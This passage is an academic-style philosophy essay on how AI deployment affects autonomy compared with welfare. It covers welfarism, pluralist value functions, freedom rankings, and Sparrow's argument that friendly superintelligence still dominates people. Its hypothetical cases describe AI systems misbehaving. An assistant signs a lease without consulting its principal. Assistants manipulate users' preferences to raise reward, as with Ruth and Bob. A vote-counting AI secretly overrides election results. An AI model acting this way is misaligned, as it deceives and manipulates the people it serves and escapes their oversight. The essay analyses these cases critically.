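People's answers are also unstable. Posner and Sunstein imagine a survey in which Americans say they would pay an average of $5 a year to protect fish in the Atlantic, a total of more than $1 billion. Researchers could probably get a similar answer for a thousand other causes, but hardly anyone would actually spend $5,000 a year on all of them. If respondents had to divide one budget among every cause, their answer for each might fall almost to zero. Experiments in which people pay real money to keep control can give firmer figures.

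A deeper problem is that people may pay for something because they think it is right rather than because they expect to benefit. Suppose a retired judge would pay $500 a year to stop an AI system from deciding criminal appeals. She might dread living under such a system, or she might think it unjust but expect to be no less happy under it. The survey produces the same $500 in both cases. Posner and Sunstein would count the payment only if the system would reduce her welfare. They suspect that people in her position would normally lose welfare, but they offer no data on how often. If they are wrong, agencies will be treating opinions about justice as benefits to the people who hold them. Their rule also gives less weight to calm people with firm principles than to people who are easily upset.

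Finally, Posner and Sunstein mention people who would pay to ban contraceptives or same-sex marriage. If autonomy counts because people want it, then a wish to limit someone else's autonomy seems to count too. Posner and Sunstein would let agencies ignore commitments that conflict with the Constitution or with statutes, but they admit that a strict welfarist might want to include them. List theorists have less trouble with this, since Hooker's list does not include control over one's neighbours.

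### Perrier's model of markets with AI systems

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, builds autonomy into the standard economic model of markets, starting from the first welfare theorem. Roughly, if everything that affects people's welfare has a price and nobody is big enough to move prices, a market outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Economists using the theorem normally assume that people choose for themselves and that machines are only equipment. Perrier asks what happens to the theorem when AI systems choose on people's behalf and influence what they want.

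The first step is to write the welfare of person $i$ as

$$W_i(x_i, r_i, s)$$

Here $x_i$ is the goods she consumes, $r_i$ is the set of rights that bear on her autonomy, and $s$ is the state of institutions, including the rules on delegation, manipulation and liability. Two people with the same income can therefore differ in welfare because only one has the right to appeal against an automated decision. Perrier counts autonomy as part of welfare because people value it for its own sake, and because satisfying a desire that someone else induced is not worth the same as satisfying one that a person formed for herself.

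Perrier then gives each AI system one of four statuses. A tool does only what its technology and assigned use determine, and a delegate chooses on behalf of someone else, its principal. Neither ever counts as having welfare, so an AI negotiator could dominate a market without having any welfare of its own in the model. An agent counts as having welfare because it directs its own economic activity, and a welfare subject counts because it may be sentient or conscious. Humans always count. Perrier does not claim that any current AI system has welfare.

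Delegates cause trouble when they pursue something other than their principal's welfare. If $U$ is the delegate's objective and $W$ is the principal's welfare, the gap is $D = U - W$. Suppose that an AI assistant can either show a woman three flats or sign a lease on the one it thinks best. Her welfare would be 10 if she chose from the three and 8.5 if the assistant signed, because she likes to decide. The assistant undervalues being consulted, so it scores the options at 9 and 9.2. It signs the lease, and she loses 1.5 units. Perrier proves a limit on such losses:

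$$W(\text{best option}) - W(\text{delegate's choice}) \le 2\max|D|$$

In this example, the assistant's score is never more than 1 unit away from her welfare, so she can lose at most 2 units. This limit makes sense only if the score and her welfare are measured on the same scale, which is hard to do for something like being consulted.

Perrier then proves that a market outcome is efficient, with autonomy included in welfare, under seven conditions:

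- A fixed decision or procedure settles which AI systems have welfare before trading starts.
- Every right that affects welfare has a price, an assigned holder or institutional protection.
- Each delegate pursues its principal's welfare, or a charge in the principal's budget corrects for the gap and leads the delegate to choose what is best for the principal.
- Nobody can manipulate another person's autonomy, beliefs or desires without compensation or regulation.
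- Prices or institutions take account of where a product came from, its quality, who is liable for it and whether it is aligned.
- Nobody can move prices, everyone with welfare chooses what is best for them within their budget, and the use of tools is fixed.
- Welfare has no sudden jumps, and people can always gain from a small change in something that has a price.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose another feasible outcome would make one person better off than the market outcome does, and nobody worse off. The person who gains must have been unable to afford her new bundle of goods and rights, or she would already have chosen it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, because otherwise they could have spent the difference on something better. The new outcome would therefore cost more in total than the market outcome. But no feasible outcome does so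 at market prices, so no such outcome exists.

These conditions are very demanding. For example, a handful of AI companies might well be able to move prices, and an AI firm could sell a cheap service while manipulating its customers. Perrier presents the theorem partly as a diagnostic, since a failed condition shows what needs fixing. The theorem also compares outcomes only under the same institutions. If an AI system had replaced parliament, the resulting market could still be efficient in this sense, and we could not use the theorem to judge whether replacing parliament had been a mistake. The model also doesn't specify how much a right is worth compared with goods.

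Perrier (2026), in a second paper, *Post-AGI Economies*, considers rights that no quantity of goods could replace. Suppose no payment would compensate a man for losing the right to refuse medication that an AI system prescribes. A government would then have to protect the right directly. A survey of what people would pay wouldn't reveal that no payment is enough, because he can't offer more money than he has. In this model, the right is still part of his welfare, even though it works much like a rule that forbids a trade.

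The follow-up also covers manipulation that happens after a government redistributes money but before people spend it. If a firm changes people's preferences in that interval, an outcome that suited their old preferences may no longer suit the new ones. Unlike pollution, manipulation changes the preferences that economists use to judge whether people are better off.

### A person who no longer wants independence

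In one hypothetical case, Ruth used to insist on making her own decisions. Over two years, her AI assistant made deciding for herself feel tiresome and praised her whenever she left a decision to it. Now she wants it to run her life. It does this well, and she is happier than before.

Adaptive preferences are preferences that have adjusted to a person's circumstances. Sen's examples are of deprived people, whose poor health or lack of schooling shows that something is wrong even if they say they are content. Ruth is healthy and prosperous, so an evaluator who checked everything except her autonomy would find no problem.

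Developers could produce this result without intending it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes the first showing and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later showing at +100. After three showings the total is +100, so a system that maximises the sum of his scores over several steps will convert him. An assistant could wear down Ruth's wish for independence for the same reason.

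Ruth has lost a great deal by her old preferences but gained by her new ones. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whether an AI system should satisfy a person's past, present or future preferences, and find problems with all of them.

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards the system for changing them |
| Those the person ends up with | Ignores all earlier objections |
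| Those the person started with | Can lock in old views or leave the person miserable later |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the person improve on them |
| Current ones, if the system doesn't alter how they develop | May leave the system little it can do |
| Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Limits the system and still allows tricks such as clickbait |
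| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set the person could come to have, all of which must approve | May permit only doing nothing |

They also point out that influence that people would welcome can produce the same numbers. Suppose Ruth had been too anxious to let any doctor treat her, and a therapy chatbot had taught her to trust one. Her scores might follow the same pattern as Bob's. To tell whether such influence helps or harms someone, a desire theorist has to consider how the change happened.

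Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible preference changes from manipulation and note that people have preferences about how their preferences change. Ruth may once have wanted not to be talked out of her independence. A desire theorist could then say that the assistant frustrated this wish, but if she has lost it too, the theorist again faces a conflict between her old and new preferences.

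*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. Perhaps Ruth wanted independence because she learned from her mistakes and distrusted flattery. If the assistant only made deference more pleasant, and gave her no reason to change her mind about mistakes or flattery, we have grounds to discount her new preference. This seems the most promising answer for a desire theorist, but it makes welfare depend on good reasons as well as desires, which moves the theory closer to an objective list theory.

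List theorists can say more directly that Ruth has lost something. On Hooker's definition, she lacks autonomy if the assistant controls her value judgements, however content she is. Wall's account suggests that she would have lost autonomy even if she had asked for the training. He distinguishes an autonomous life from one that a person merely chose, and cites John Stuart Mill's view that women who freely entered polygamous marriages gave up their individuality. Ordinary marriages also limit later choices, but they leave a person enough room to keep running her own life.

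Ruth could still be better off overall. If her lost autonomy was worth 3 units of welfare and her extra contentment is worth 4, a list theorist would have to conclude that the training benefited her. Anyone who still thinks the assistant's developer wronged her needs a different objection, such as the one raised when a doctor fails to respect a patient by overriding her refusal of treatment that would help her. Wall treats this demand for respect as separate from autonomy's contribution to well-being.

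### A community that doesn't notice its loss

Suppose a town votes on its budget, schools and policing, but the AI system that counts the votes replaces the results with whatever it judges best for residents. Its judgement is good, and nobody ever finds out that it changed the results.

A hedonist thinks the residents have lost nothing. Posner and Sunstein's method gives much the same answer, because they are concerned with the distress people feel when others violate their commitments, and here nobody feels any. A survey beforehand might have shown that residents would pay a lot to prevent this, but those amounts would overstate the distress that followed.

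Desire theories can handle this better, since a desire can go unfulfilled without the person knowing. Hooker's example is an amateur sleuth who spends her last five years on a missing child and dies wrongly believing she has solved the case. Residents who want their votes to decide things are in a similar position. Some satisfaction theories allow for this too. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes L. W. Sumner's view that happiness counts as well-being only if it does not rest on fundamental errors about one's life, and a false belief about who governs the town might be such an error.

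Deciding which desires count is difficult. A resident may also want honest elections in a country she will never visit. If rigging those elections lowers her welfare, then almost anything in the world can lower it. A desire theorist can avoid this by counting only desires about a person's own life, but it is debatable whether these include a desire about how her town is run.

The town's case is harder for list theorists than Ruth's. The residents have lost collective self-government, which Hooker's list doesn't include. Their personal autonomy has hardly changed, since one vote among thousands rarely decided anything. A list theorist could add taking part in self-government as a further good, but would need to explain why it benefits each resident, including those who never vote. Otherwise the loss is to the town but not to any individual, and a welfarist cannot count it.

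Perrier's model can include the loss because, in it, institutions affect each person's welfare directly, even if nobody notices the change. But it doesn't explain why the residents are worse off.

### Counting autonomy twice

An evaluator who accepts that autonomy is part of welfare might still add a separate autonomy term, to be on the safe side. Let $G$ stand for the other goods in a person's life, $A$ for units of autonomy, and $a$ for the welfare that each unit brings. Her welfare is then $W = G + aA$. With a separate autonomy weight $\lambda$, the total becomes

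$$W + \lambda A = G + (a+\lambda)A$$

If $\lambda$ stands for the same benefit as $a$, the evaluator has counted that benefit twice. Suppose that without an AI system people have 7 units of other goods and autonomy worth 3, and with it they have 12 units of other goods and no autonomy. Total welfare is then higher with deployment, at 12 units compared with 10. If the evaluator adds the 3 units for autonomy again, the total without deployment rises to 13, and deployment wrongly appears worse.

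Posner and Sunstein discuss a related worry from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Suppose a city is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin argued that counting their wishes gives swimmers double weight. Posner and Sunstein doubt this, since the wishes belong to different people. Similarly, a man who would pay to protect his neighbour's right to refuse an AI doctor arguably has a wish separate from hers. But an evaluator who adds his payment to hers will value the autonomy of well-liked people more than that of lonely ones.

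Whether a separate term for autonomy double-counts it depends on how much the welfare measure already reflects it. QALYs and consumption reflect very little autonomy, so a term added to Bostrom's life-year totals would mostly count something they leave out. Satisfaction scores probably reflect some, because people who resent losing control are likely to report lower satisfaction. Estimates of what people would pay reflect however much weight respondents gave autonomy when they answered, which researchers may not know.

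A person can also believe that autonomy makes lives go better and also matters apart from that. Then both $a$ and $\lambda$ belong in the total, but $\lambda$ should cover only the value autonomy has beyond its benefit to people. This additional value is hard to estimate, because someone who says that autonomy matters a great deal to her rarely says how much of this is concern for her own welfare.

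## The view that autonomy is a separate value to be weighed against welfare

Pluralists think that autonomy has value beyond any benefit it brings to the people who have it, and that evaluators should weigh this value against welfare. They would give up some life-years or consumption to keep people in charge of their own lives, but not an unlimited amount. Welfarists object that no welfare should be given up for autonomy for its own sake, while other critics object that values of such different kinds cannot be weighed against each other at all.

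### Equal welfare, unequal liberty

Suppose Ann's welfare is 9 and Ben's is 3. A government could tax Ann to pay for Ben's physiotherapy, which would bring them to 7 and 6. It could instead let Ben, who enjoys having power over people, decide where Ann may travel. Suppose this would also bring them to 7 and 6, after counting all of Ann's frustration. Anyone who ranks outcomes only by welfare must rank the two policies equally, so if they prefer the tax to doing nothing, they must also prefer letting Ben control Ann's travel to doing nothing.

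Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, takes a similar argument from the political philosopher John Rawls, who complained that utilitarians have to count the pleasure some people take in other people's lesser liberty. Rawls thought such pleasure wrong in itself. Sen points out that a critic of welfarism can assume much less. It is enough that Ben's pleasure in controlling Ann counts for slightly less than equal pleasure from a good meal, because a welfarist cannot discount a pleasure for its source. (Sen also thinks that taking liberty seriously may mean giving up the Pareto principle, on which an outcome that is better for everyone is the better outcome.)

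A welfarist could reply that controlling Ann doesn't really benefit Ben, so his welfare is still 3. List theorists can easily say this. But Sen uses "utility" to mean pleasure or the fulfilment of desires, and he calls a view non-welfarist if it counts oppression as bad for a person however they feel about it. By that standard, Hooker is not a welfarist either, because he puts autonomy on his list of goods. Much of Sen's case is therefore against a narrow account of welfare, and people who think only welfare matters can accept that part.

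He goes further in his example about pay, saying that a woman should get the same pay as her male colleagues simply because she does the same work, and not mainly because she would otherwise be worse off than they are. Someone might similarly say that a resident should have a vote because the laws bind her, whether or not voting makes her life better. If that is right, something other than welfare gives her a claim to a vote.

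Sen's distinction between well-being and agency gives pluralists another argument. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* explains that he also distinguishes achieving something from being free to achieve it, and that the two distinctions together yield four things to assess. For example, if a retired nurse wants to restore a wetland, an evaluator could ask how well her life goes, how far her goals succeed, and how free she is to pursue each. If an AI system restores the wetland before she can start, her goal succeeds and her health and comfort don't suffer, but she loses the chance to do it herself. An evaluator who records only her well-being may miss this. But the distinction doesn't prove that the lost chance matters, and a list theorist could say that it made her life go worse.

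*A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson 2019) recounts another of Sen's cases, which has the same difficulty. Two people are starving, one because she has no food and the other because she is fasting for religious reasons. Sen thinks the second is in a better situation overall because she could eat. That seems right, but she is also living by her faith, which many theories of welfare would count as a benefit to her.

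### The experience machine

People often cite Nozick's experience machine against welfarism. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, and if their refusal is reasonable, something besides experience must matter. Nozick thought that people want to do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with reality.

The experience machine is an argument against hedonism. Desire theorists and list theorists can say that a woman who plugs in is worse off, which is a welfarist reason to stay out. To use the case against welfarism in general, we would have to stipulate that she is no worse off in any respect and then ask whether plugging in is still a mistake. It is hard to have a firm intuition about that. People may also refuse to plug in because they doubt that the machine would work or are attached to the life they have.

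Nozick also imagined a result machine, which would produce in the real world whatever a person's own efforts would have produced. This is closer to the arranged future, because bridges get built, diseases get cured and nobody is deceived. Anyone who still objects must care about doing things as well as about the results. But a list theorist can count doing things as part of a good life, so this example doesn't refute welfarism either.

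Experience machines also raise a question for pluralists about why autonomy matters. A person who plugs in after careful thought has made an autonomous choice, perhaps her last. If autonomy matters because people should get to choose, others ought to let her, but if it matters because a life should contain continuing self-direction, her choice has destroyed something valuable. People might likewise vote freely for a future arranged for them, so an evaluator has to know whether a measure of autonomy is meant to capture free choice or continuing self-direction.

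### Four social value functions

A social value function ranks outcomes by welfare together with at least one other value. Economists have usually ranked outcomes by welfare alone, but this restriction came later. Suzumura (2016), in *Pigou's "Old" Welfare Economics, Hicks's Farewell to Welfarism, and Sen's Non-Consequentialist Economics*, quotes Paul Samuelson, who in 1947 would admit any ethical opinion into the function as long as it ranked outcomes consistently. The standard version makes social welfare depend only on individual utilities, $f(u_1, u_2, \dots, u_n)$. John Hicks, who had helped to rebuild welfare economics in the 1930s, abandoned welfarism in the late 1950s.

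Let $W$ stand for welfare, including whatever benefit people get from autonomy, and $A$ for autonomy. Imagine four futures. In the arranged future, an AI system decides everything important. In the guided future, it draws up short lists for people to choose from. In the advised future, people hear its advice and then decide for themselves, and in the unaided future they decide without the system. The numbers below are illustrative.

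| Future | $W$ | $A$ | Additive ($W + A$) | Multiplicative ($W \times A$) | Additive, with a minimum $A$ of 3 | Autonomy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranged | 20 | 1 | 21 (1st) | 20 (4th) | Below minimum (4th) | 4th |
| Guided | 16 | 4 | 20 (2nd) | 64 (2nd) | 20 (1st) | 3rd |
| Advised | 10 | 7 | 17 (3rd) | 70 (1st) | 17 (2nd) | 2nd |
| Unaided | 5 | 9 | 14 (4th) | 45 (3rd) | 14 (3rd) | 1st |

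Each function puts a different future first, even though all four use the same facts.

The additive function is $V = W + \lambda A$, where the autonomy weight $\lambda$ is the number of units of welfare that one unit of autonomy is worth. In the table $\lambda$ is 1. Because $\lambda$ is constant, enough welfare can make up for any loss of autonomy. For example, a future with no autonomy and a welfare of 22 would beat all four in the table. Of the four, the arranged future is best if $\lambda$ is below 1.33, the guided future between 1.33 and 2, the advised future between 2 and 2.5, and the unaided future above 2.5.

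Under the multiplicative function, autonomy is worth more when people have little of it and their lives otherwise go well. In the arranged future, a small gain in autonomy is worth 20 times as much welfare, while in the unaided future it is worth only about half as much. This variation is plausible, since a hungry person may care more about food than about having more say in how things are run. But the function gives a world of happy people with no autonomy a value of zero, the same as an empty world. If welfare is negative, more autonomy makes the outcome worse. The ranking also depends on where the evaluator sets zero on the welfare scale. If every welfare figure were 10 higher, the unaided future would overtake the guided one, by 135 to 104, whereas an additive ranking would stay the same.

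An evaluator can set a minimum level of autonomy, here 3, and rank every future below it behind every future that meets it. Above the minimum, the evaluator trades autonomy against welfare in the ordinary way. This fits the distinction between basic and ideal autonomy. It also makes the choice of minimum extremely important, because 6 extra units of welfare can make up for a fall in autonomy from 9 to 3, but no amount of welfare can make up for a fall from 3 to 2.9.

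Lexical priority means comparing autonomy first and using welfare only to break ties, as a dictionary compares second letters only when the first letters match. Sen attributes a priority of this kind to Rawls, who allowed no trade-offs between basic liberties and economic gains. Rawls applied it to a limited set of liberties, which is easier to defend than giving priority to any gain in autonomy, however small. If an evaluator measures autonomy finely, exact ties are rare, so welfare hardly ever counts. A future with a welfare of 1 and an autonomy of 9.01 would rank above all four futures in the table.

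An additive function can also represent lexical priority if it gives autonomy a large enough weight. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, shows this for a related problem in which both quantities come in whole steps. Here, if autonomy comes in whole units and welfare always lies between 0 and 20, a $\lambda$ of 21 gives the autonomy-first ranking. So an evaluator who insists on lexical priority may still be giving autonomy a finite, though very large, weight against welfare.

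### Counting options

To use any of these functions, an evaluator needs a number for $A$. It could be the share of important decisions that people make for themselves. If a woman's work counts for 0.5, her family life for 0.3 and her medical care for 0.2, and an AI system decides only her medical care, she scores 0.8. But somebody has to choose those weights, and she might disagree with them.

Counting options avoids this. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2004) describes a proposal by the philosopher Hillel Steiner to list a person's possible actions and calculate the share she is free to take. If she is free to take 60 of 80 actions, her freedom is 0.75.

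In 1990 the economists Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked what follows from some simple conditions on such a measure. They required the ranking to be transitive, so that if one set of options offers at least as much freedom as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, the first offers at least as much as the third. They added three conditions:

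- Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, doesn't change which offers more freedom.

They proved that the only ranking that meets these conditions is by the number of options. For example, a choice between teaching and nursing must offer as much freedom as a choice between law and farming. Teaching alone and law alone offer equal freedom, so adding nursing to both makes {teaching, nursing} equal to {law, nursing}. Nursing alone and farming alone are also equal, so adding law to both makes {law, nursing} equal to {law, farming}. By transitivity, {teaching, nursing} equals {law, farming}. The same method shows that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom, and the second and third conditions imply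 that every larger set offers more freedom than every smaller one.

It follows from this principle that a choice among four brands of toothpaste offers more freedom than a choice among three careers, and that an AI system could make up for taking away someone's vote by offering her two more ringtones. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the principle "naive", and most people who work on the problem treat the result as a warning against measuring freedom with so little information.

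Sen blames the first condition. If he wants to walk home from the office, being allowed only to walk seems to give him more freedom than being allowed only to hop home on one leg. Foster confirms that this condition is mainly responsible for the result. Even if we weaken the other two so that extra options never reduce freedom but needn't increase it, the only possible rankings either count options up to some maximum or treat all sets as equal.

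Pluralists can partly defend the first condition. Walking is better than hopping because it is more comfortable, and the evaluator has already counted comfort under $W$, so including it under $A$ would be double counting. But this defence doesn't work for the toothpaste case, because the extra brand adds nothing worth having under either $W$ or $A$.

One repair is to count only options that somebody might sensibly want. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option essential if removing it would reduce a person's freedom. To compare two sets of options, they pool them, identify the essential options in the pool, and give the higher rank to the set that contributes more of these. The resulting rankings can be circular. Suppose a place at medical school would make three warehouse jobs pointless to have, but would leave two apprenticeships worth considering.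 The jobs rank above the apprenticeships by three essential options to two, the apprenticeships rank above medical school by two to one, and medical school ranks above the jobs by one to none. Puppe and Xu conclude that their approach needs more information about the options.

Gustafsson goes further and argues that freedom of choice has no value for its own sake. Reasonable people disagree about whether to buy insurance or do without, so being free to do either seems better than having to buy it, even for someone who would buy it anyway. Adding an offer of free insurance can't make that freedom less valuable. But once insurance is free, nobody sensible would pay for it or do without, so those two options add nothing to having free insurance alone. It follows that having to take free insurance involves more valuable freedom of choice than having to buy it, which is absurd because neither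 involves any choice.

Some philosophers reject the step about options that nobody sensible would take. Thomas Hurka argues that someone who picks the best of ten options has also turned down nine, and so is responsible for more of what happens. Gustafsson replies with the example of an employer who lets a worker cut her own pay by any amount she likes. It is hard to see what the worker gains from this.

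A pluralist could instead argue that the offer of free insurance makes her freedom less valuable. The offer makes her better off, but it also turns a real decision into a formality. An AI system that found one obviously best option in every part of life would have the same effect on a large scale. In any case, Gustafsson's argument concerns the value of having options. A person could value running her life by her own reasons, or not being at anyone's mercy, without caring how many options she has.

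### Measuring what people can do

Sen's alternative is the capability approach, which assesses the ways of living that are really open to a person and that she has reason to value. Sen argues for it with the case of a disabled man who has an ordinary income and a cheerful temperament. An evaluator who looked only at his happiness or only at his income would see no disadvantage, but he can do less with his money than other people can with theirs.

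*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) applies this approach to AI systems meant to assist people. What a person can do depends on her resources, her characteristics and the society she lives in. An older woman can read library books if she can see, knows the language, can reach a library and lives where nobody stops her from going. An AI system can change any of these conditions.

London and Heidari's first condition is that an AI system must leave a person with at least one way of living that meets a minimum standard for every basic capability. Their list of basic capabilities comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and includes bodily health, affiliation, practical reason and control over one's environment. A care robot that kept the woman in perfect health but never let her leave her flat would probably fail this condition, because health cannot make up for losing contact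 with other people. But the condition is weak, as they acknowledge. A robot that reduced her acceptable ways of living from a thousand to one would still meet it.

They therefore add that people must be free to pursue their own reasonable plans. They score a way of living separately on each of a person's goals and don't combine the scores into a total. Suppose a man can choose among three lives, which score 8 for career and 4 for family, 5 and 7, or 4 and 6. He can rule out the third because it is worse than the second on both goals. His values don't determine which of the first two he should choose, so an AI assistant that picked one for him would be making a decision he has not yet made, however well it knew him.

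An evaluator could measure $A$ by people's capabilities, but not by the whole of Nussbaum's list, since life and bodily health are already part of $W$. Practical reason and control over one's environment are better candidates, but even these may not capture why a person lacks an option. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik imagine a man who cannot become a footballer because the state bars Black players and another who cannot because of a physical handicap. Their options might be identical, but the first man seems to have lost more freedom. Similarly, it may matter whether an AI system closes a career by doing the work better than people can or by vetoing applicants.

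### Values without a common measure

Some critics accept that autonomy and welfare both matter but deny that anyone can say how much of one is worth how much of the other. The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for such cases. Suppose a voter has thought hard about the guided and advised futures and judges neither better. Now add one day of healthy life for everyone to the guided future. If the two futures had been equal, the extra day would make the guided one better, so if she still judges neither better, they were not equal. A function that gives each future a number can't represent this judgement, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Lexical priority can't represent it either, because it also ranks every pair.

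The voter may be unsure which future is better, as someone can be unsure which of two distant mountains is higher. But even if she isn't, the argument doesn't show that autonomy and welfare can never be compared. If a city lets an AI system time its traffic lights without consulting drivers, and this saves 50 lives a year, the gain is clearly worth the loss of control. The philosopher Ruth Chang similarly argues that Mozart was a greater artist than a very bad painter, though music and painting have no common unit. If we then imagine a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, it would be strange for one small improvement to make the comparison with Mozart impossible. She suggests that two things may be "on a par" when neither is better and they are not equal.

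A cautious evaluator could rank one future above another only if it is at least as good in both welfare and autonomy and better in at least one. Foster describes such rankings, which leave some pairs undecided. This rule would leave every pair in the table of four futures undecided, because each gain in welfare comes with a loss of autonomy.

A range of weights works better. Suppose people disagree about $\lambda$ but all put it between 1.5 and 2.1. The guided future is then better than both the arranged and the unaided futures at every weight in the range, so the evaluator can rule those two out without settling the disagreement. Only the guided and advised futures remain, and a vote could decide between them. But people also disagree about the range. If some voters put $\lambda$ at 1, the arranged future can no longer be ruled out.

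Incomplete rankings create a further problem when choices come one after another. Suppose a government moves from the advised future to the guided one, which is permissible because neither ranks higher. Later it moves to a version of the advised future with a welfare of 9.9 instead of 10. This is also permissible, because that version still ranks above the guided future at a weight of 2.1 and below it at 1.5. After two permissible moves, the government is left with something worse than it started with. It can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up, but then it has to keep track of its past choices.

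### Adding up autonomy or counting it once

An evaluator also has to decide how autonomy grows with the number of people and years. In a standard calculation, twice as many equally good years contain twice as much welfare. Personal autonomy could add up in the same way, but collective self-government does not seem to grow in proportion to population. India, for example, has more than 200 times as many people as Denmark, but it would be odd to say that it has 200 times as much self-government.

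Suppose an evaluator decides that the autonomy in today's world is worth 100 billion life-years. The world has about 8 billion people with an average of 40 years left to live, or 320 billion life-years in total. Autonomy is then worth 31% as much as welfare. The table shows how this percentage changes if people live for 1,400 years, and if there are also 100 times as many of them.

| How autonomy counts | Today's world | 1,400-year lives | 1,400-year lives, 100 times as many people |
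|---|---|---|---|
| For each person in each year | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Once for humanity in each year | 31% | 31% | 0.3% |
| Once for humanity, ever | 31% | 0.9% | 0.009% |

If autonomy counts only once, the welfare gain from longer lives for today's population is enough to make it almost irrelevant, whereas autonomy that counts for each person in each year keeps its importance however large the future is.

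Adding up autonomy across people correctly counts a system that controls a million people as worse than one that controls ten, but it also lets many trivial losses outweigh a terrible one. Suppose an AI system changes the default settings on a billion phones and takes away a thousandth of each owner's autonomy for one day. The total loss is about 2,700 person-years of autonomy, while enslaving one person for 40 years takes away only 40. Instead of using a simple sum, an evaluator could set a minimum for each person or give extra weight to large individual losses.

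Treating self-government as a single fact about humanity avoids this problem but can overlook the domination of a minority. If voters let an AI system dominate a minority, they may still be governing themselves, so the evaluator would record no loss. An evaluator who cares about both kinds of autonomy needs a separately weighted term for each.

Counting self-government once for each year seems better than counting it once and for all, because losing it for ten years is not as bad as losing it forever. An evaluator who prefers to count it once must choose carefully which world to use in setting its value. If self-government has a fixed value equal to 31% of the welfare in the world of 1,400-year lives, it is worth about eleven times as much as all the welfare in today's world.

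## The view that autonomy and dignity limit what may be deployed

Pluralists would let an AI system take away some autonomy if people gained enough welfare in return. Other critics think certain deployments would be impermissible however much welfare they produced. They have in mind cases like that of a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs. Almost everyone thinks the surgeon may not do this, even though it would save more lives than it took.

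A constraint limits what people may do to bring about an outcome, and they may not trade it off against benefits in the ordinary way. It differs from giving autonomy lexical priority in a social value function, which ranks outcomes. Suppose a rival state is about to launch an AI system that will rule a billion people without any check. Another government can prevent this only by launching its own system, which will rule half a billion. An evaluator who ranks outcomes by how many people are dominated would favor launching. Someone who accepts a constraint against domination would say that the government may not dominate half a billion people, even to spare a larger number. Critics think this puts the government's own innocence ahead of the people it could have helped. Defenders answer that the government has no right to use the half billion people as a means of sparing others.

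Consent can lift some constraints. The surgeon may take a kidney from a visitor who freely offers it, and a company might be allowed to deploy a system that the public has agreed to.

### Sparrow's argument against friendly AI

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that if computers ever took control, people would survive at their sufferance and, with luck, become their pets. Many researchers have since tried to work out how to make a superintelligent system friendly. The philosopher Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that success would not solve the problem, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets". His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

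1. People are free only if nobody dominates them, meaning that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in their choices.
2. A superintelligent system could interfere in people's choices at will.
3. Benevolence affects how the system would use this power but does not remove it.
4. Therefore, even a friendly superintelligent system would make people unfree.

The account of freedom comes from Philip Pettit, who holds that laws can interfere with citizens without dominating them, as long as lawmakers have to follow citizens' interests as citizens themselves see them. Sparrow argues that a friendly AI system would still be a dictator, even if it interfered only for people's good. Power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", which requires that rulers justify themselves in terms citizens accept and that unconvinced citizens can stop them, in the last resort by overthrowing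 them. Those who worry about superintelligence assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. On that assumption, people could not stop a friendly AI system once they changed their minds, even if it had asked them what they wanted and faithfully carried it out.

Some researchers hope for a guarantee that the system will never want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case strains republican intuitions, but he thinks people would still be unfree, because the system could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design kept it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could build such a system or that it would count as a genuine agent. Making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake its designers had made about people's interests.

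This is the least convincing part of the argument. Two systems could behave identically forever even if one could form a wish to harm people but never does, and the other is unable to form one. It is hard to believe that people living with the first would be slaves while people living with the second would be free.

Sparrow also uses what Pettit calls the eyeball test. Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even if some are much richer. People living with a superintelligent system would have good reason to flatter it, much as dogs work to please their owners. They would also find it hard to plan while wondering how it might react. Sparrow thinks many women and employees already know what it is like to live with someone who could make trouble for them on a whim.

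Even if every premise of Sparrow's argument is true, it shows only that people would be unfree. Sparrow calls this a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence, but he allows that people should agree to become an AI system's pets if the benefits were spectacular enough. To turn his argument into a constraint on deployment, we need to add that nobody may place others under a master without their agreement, however much those others would gain. Most people accept this about slavery, even when the slaves are well fed. Someone who finds a future arranged by AI attractive will deny that it is like slavery.

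### Luck's reply

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, uses a plane journey to explain why the argument matters. People board planes because the best outcome, a safe arrival, is good and a crash is unlikely. If the best outcome were a hijacking in which everyone was released after several traumatic days, people would stay at home whatever the odds of a crash. Likewise, if even a friendly superintelligent system would be bad for people, they can decide not to build one without estimating the probability of catastrophe. Luck adds that this holds only if the alternatives are no worse. Passengers with a fatal illness might accept the hijacking to reach a hospital, and Bostrom thinks everyone now alive is in roughly their position.

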